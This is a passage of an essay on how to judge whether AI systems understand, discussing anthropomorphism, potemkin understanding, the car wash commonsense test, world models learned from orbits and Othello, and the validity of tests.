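We can't assume that the same division holds for an AI system, and something that affects its decisions might be in the part it can't report. A researcher who suspects this can test a description the way Li and colleagues tested their probes, by changing the activations and checking whether the system then behaves as the description implies. If it doesn't, the description is wrong or incomplete, even if she has no word for what is missing.

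## Likeness to humans as a test of understanding

Many judgments about AI depend on whether a system works like a brain, although a researcher can change a network's activations and observe the effects without asking that question. Even if we could measure exactly how much a system shares with people, we would still have to decide how that overlap bears on understanding. Some overlap might be necessary for understanding, or enough of it might be sufficient. Or overlap might only be evidence of understanding, which other evidence can outweigh.

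### Understanding without close overlap

Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old, and later became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge. He taught optics to sighted students, including the theory of colour. He couldn't have sorted ribbons by colour and didn't know what red looks like, but he could explain why a rainbow has the colours it does. So sight isn't necessary for understanding colour, as the experiments with people born blind also suggested.

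Saunderson's internal representations may still have had much in common with his students'. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green. AlphaZero is a better test of whether understanding requires representations that overlap with ours, because it plays better chess than any human and uses some concepts that grandmasters find unnatural. But it shares many other concepts with human players, so it shows only that the overlap needn't be close. The objection that AlphaZero doesn't understand chess because it can't explain its moves is about a missing ability, and would apply equally to a person who played brilliantly but could never say why.

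Someone could also define understanding as something only brains can do, which would make likeness necessary. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that no experiment could then show that a machine understands, because a silicon system would fail whatever it did.

### Two opposite errors

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to a non-human system that lacks them, as when a reader takes GPT-3's report of pandemic anxiety literally. Anthropocentrism is denying that a non-human system has an ability because the system doesn't have it in the human way. These opposite errors rest on the same assumption, that any system with an ability has it the way humans do.

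*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes anthropomorphism as automatic even among experts. It counts the use of tests made for people among the anthropomorphic assumptions in AI research. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers have paid much less attention to anthropocentrism, and they describe two forms of it.

They call one form auxiliary oversight, which means concluding that a system lacks an ability when something incidental to the task caused it to fail. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching a verb to its subject across nested clauses, as in "The keys that the man beside the cars holds are rusty". Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to the prompt,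 the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. A few examples are unlikely to have taught the models English grammar, so they probably had the ability already.

The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, means discounting a success because the system's method isn't human. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with an imaginary model that adds by a general method people don't use, but a real network comes close. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero at some limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 = 3. Their clock had 113 hours. The network learned to represent each number $a$ by angles $\theta_a$, and to combine them using identities such as

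$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

The network adds numbers on a clock by multiplying cosines. No person adds that way, though picturing the hand of a clock going round is distantly similar. The network's method worked on sums that weren't in the training data, which a table of memorised answers couldn't do. It would be strange to deny that the network can add on a clock just because children learn to do it differently.

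Networks of this kind can also look less able than they are. Partway through training, the network had formed the general method, but previously memorised answers interfered with it. A tester who looked only at the network's scores on new sums would have missed the method.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Having senses and a brain like those of someone who understands is clearly not sufficient for understanding, since a student who fails physics has much the same eyes, ears and brain as a classmate who passes. Giving the same answers as someone who understands can more easily seem sufficient, because exams judge understanding by answers.

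Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define "haiku" wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. An examiner who hears the correct definition can therefore be fairly confident that the student could recognise a haiku or write one.

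The researchers call a minimal set of questions a keystone if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each possible definition or example as valid or invalid, with $f^*$ as the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after villages that were only facades, if

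$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the keystone, but } f\neq f^*.$$

For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models also had to say whether something was an example of a concept, produce examples, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. Their definitions were correct 94% of the time. But on concepts they had defined correctly, they got about 28% of the classification questions wrong and failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks.

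The published figure for classification is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the results look worse. But the essay halves the figures for all three tasks, although the researchers doubled only the classification figure. Its better objection is that the study had no human comparison group. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The essay still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

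Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by also requiring several correct classifications before they credited a model with passing the keystone. Models that met this stricter requirement gave only modestly better answers afterward. They also asked the models, all from 2025 or earlier, to judge examples the models had produced themselves. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 32% for GPT-4o to under 2% for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. The low rate for o3-mini suggests that language models don't have to contradict themselves this often.

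The researchers say that tests made for people are valid for models *only if* models misunderstand things in human ways. Their formal argument shows only that the tests are valid *if* models do so. A test can also be valid for a system with strange misunderstandings if it catches them. Suppose a model thought that every haiku had to mention a frog. An examiner used to human students might not expect this, but asking for ten haikus about trains would reveal it. Test designers need to know how models go wrong, but models don't have to go wrong the way people do for a test to be valid.

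### Right answers for the wrong reason

In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking, which would leave the dirty car at home. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that only five models answered correctly every time. But when the company had 10,000 people answer the same question, only 71.5% said "drive". Presumably nearly all the others knew what a car wash was for, so one such mistake is weak evidence that a model doesn't know.

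*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging non-humans against an inflated idea of human ability. Someone does this if they take a chatbot's careless mistake as proof that it understands nothing but excuse the same mistake in a friend.

A correct answer can mislead too. A model might answer "drive" because it has registered that the car needs to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, distinguished between these by changing the errand. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, changes which action makes sense. They scored each model's selectivity as

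$$S=p_A-p_R,$$

where $p_A$ is how often it chose the more cautious option, such as driving, when an unstated requirement made this necessary, and $p_R$ is how often it chose that option when the requirement was gone. A model that always recommends driving scores zero.

| | Cautious option when necessary | Cautious option when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
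| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth of the ten models on selectivity, but it would have come first on an ordinary test, which includes only the first kind of question. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the raters mostly agreed. Unnecessary caution is also a milder failure than sending someone to the car wash without a car, since driving 50 metres to buy a gift card is lazy but not absurd.

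In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models that anyone can download. Six preferred walking when it was near and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The models seemed to treat the need for the car as one consideration among several, when it should have settled the matter. However, they had to answer without reasoning first, so some of the failure could be due to the test conditions. Overlooking that possibility would be an example of auxiliary oversight.

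These models date from spring 2026 or before, and newer ones are much more capable. But the same kind of gap appeared in *Humanity's First Exam*, where even the best models did worse when they had to get every variant of a question right.

### When likeness is good evidence

Likeness to people can still count in favour of understanding. How much it counts depends on how likely the same answer would be if the system didn't understand:

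$$\frac{P(\text{understands}\mid\text{answer})}{P(\text{does not}\mid\text{answer})}=\frac{P(\text{understands})}{P(\text{does not})}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{understands})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{does not})}.$$

A correct answer can be good evidence that a person understands something but nearly worthless as evidence that a language model does. To use invented percentages, suppose we start with even odds that a student understands haikus. If 90% of students who understand them can define them, and 10% of the rest can, a correct definition raises the odds to 9 to 1. A language model has probably read many definitions of "haiku". If we start with even odds again, but 99% of models that understand haikus can define them and 90% of the rest can, a correct definition raises the odds only to 1.1 to 1.

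Likeness on one task is also a poor guide to likeness on another. *CogGym* (2026) compared models' answers with people's in experiments from 100 published papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's similarity to people varied greatly within a topic, and sometimes between experiments in the same paper. The study found no sign that models become less human-like when they surpass people, so better performance can't explain most of their differences from people.

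Likeness to humans is closer to being the right standard on some subjects than on others. A model that correctly predicts whether most people would find a remark rude has answered that question correctly, but people's guesses don't matter when the question is where a planet will be next week.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from their elliptical orbits. Newton later explained those orbits by the same force that makes apples fall. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

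They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions, each from a different solar system, and it learned to predict the next position almost perfectly. They then trained it further on some true values of the force on a planet, and asked it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that would fit them, hoping to find Newton's law,

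$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Instead they got formulas such as $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance makes no difference, and a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A much simpler method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time, so the task was possible.

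The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten force values from each of several solar systems and asked them to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't tell the models in the prompt that the numbers were forces, and producing hundreds of numbers is hard in itself.

A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced the original failure to the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

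Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network that could look back over 100 positions then represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler might have. A network that could see only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly instead. For short time steps, the next position is roughly

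$$\mathbf r_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_i|^3}\,\mathbf r_i,$$

where $\mathbf r_i$ is the planet's current position, $\Delta t$ is the time step, $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is a constant. The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if nothing pulled on it, and the last is the effect of the sun's gravity. A network that sees only two positions can therefore hardly make good predictions without working out something equivalent to the force.

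The network with the longer history made more accurate predictions but represented the force less well, so anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would pick it. Liu and colleagues expect that a network using the force would do better in situations unlike its training, such as a spacecraft firing its engine, but they didn't test this.

The original network's predictions followed no single law, human or otherwise. A single unfamiliar law that worked everywhere would have been a success, and perhaps a discovery. Success therefore did not require a human theory, although expecting a network to use Newton's law may look anthropocentric.

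### Tests that don't depend on likeness

We can judge a system by what it can do with what it has learned, whatever the system is made of. Keyon Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that his criterion is whether a model has a stable but flexible framework for reasoning in unfamiliar conditions. Part of this is generalisation, which means succeeding in cases and tasks that differ from those in training.

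Consistency is another test of understanding, and Vafa and colleagues measured it with the board game Othello, in which different orders of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other lists of moves. If the network relied on the board, it should give two lists the same label whenever they led to the same board, and often give them different labels when they didn't. Both measures are necessary, because a network that labelled every list 1 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

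On a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one, a network of the type used in language models scored 0.70 and 0.62. It often treated different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. Yet training on moves had taught it something useful about the board, since it could learn to tell which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained network. A network can evidently represent the board, as the earlier Othello experiment found, without fully relying on that representation in every new task.

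Another test is to intervene on a system's activations or on the question and check whether the system responds properly. Its advice should change if the couch is replaced with a lamp, but not if only the couch's colour changes.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, set out conditions for saying that a network has a "world model". Othello-GPT met two of them, because a simple probe could decode the board from its activations and changing those activations changed its moves. For the world model to count as learned, Li and colleagues also require that the same probe not work on the raw input.

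Beckmann and Queloz also look at how a network is organised and distinguish three levels of understanding. A network has conceptual understanding when it connects different appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding when it keeps track of facts as they change, and principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a compact method that connects them. On this account, the clock arithmetic network could have principled understanding of its sums even though its method is not a human one.

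Testers also need to check that a test measures what they think it does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies psychology's standard that tests of the same ability should agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities. If defining, recognising and writing rhymes all depend on understanding rhyme, models that are good at one should usually be good at the others. If they aren't, at least one of the tests measures something else.

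### Deciding what counts as the same task

All of these tests depend on human categories. People decided that buying a gift card and washing a car are relevantly different errands, and that two lists of Othello moves are equivalent if they lead to the same board. A system that sorted gems into "grue" and "not grue" would look inconsistent to anyone who tested it on "green", even though it applied its own category consistently. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg face this problem too. When they can't describe the world mathematically, one option they offer is to consider only features that a person could reasonably understand.

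Researchers can also disagree about which parts of a task matter. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also required counting positions, which the models did badly. People will see the two sets of puzzles as the same task only if they think counting is incidental to the reasoning.

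Millière and Rathkopf reply to a similar objection, that human thought is the only proper standard because it is our only undisputed example of thinking with language. They agree that we have to start from human abilities, but argue that we can treat these as a guide to what to look for rather than a requirement, and revise our categories as we learn how a system works. In the Othello study, for example, the researchers began with the board, found that networks didn't follow it closely, and then tested whether the networks grouped positions by the moves available. That grouping explained many of the apparent inconsistencies.

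The dispute over the shuffled alphabet can be tested in the same way. If counting is the obstacle, models that can use a computer program to count should solve the shuffled puzzles. If they still fail, that explanation is wrong. Human categories also matter less once a test has begun, because a planet's position doesn't depend on how anyone classifies planets.

This reply resolves only part of the difficulty, because researchers can't test groupings that nobody has thought of. A system that consistently uses such a grouping might appear confused. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against understanding when the system's categories may be very different from ours. It is stronger evidence when the tester has also looked for other patterns in the system's mistakes.
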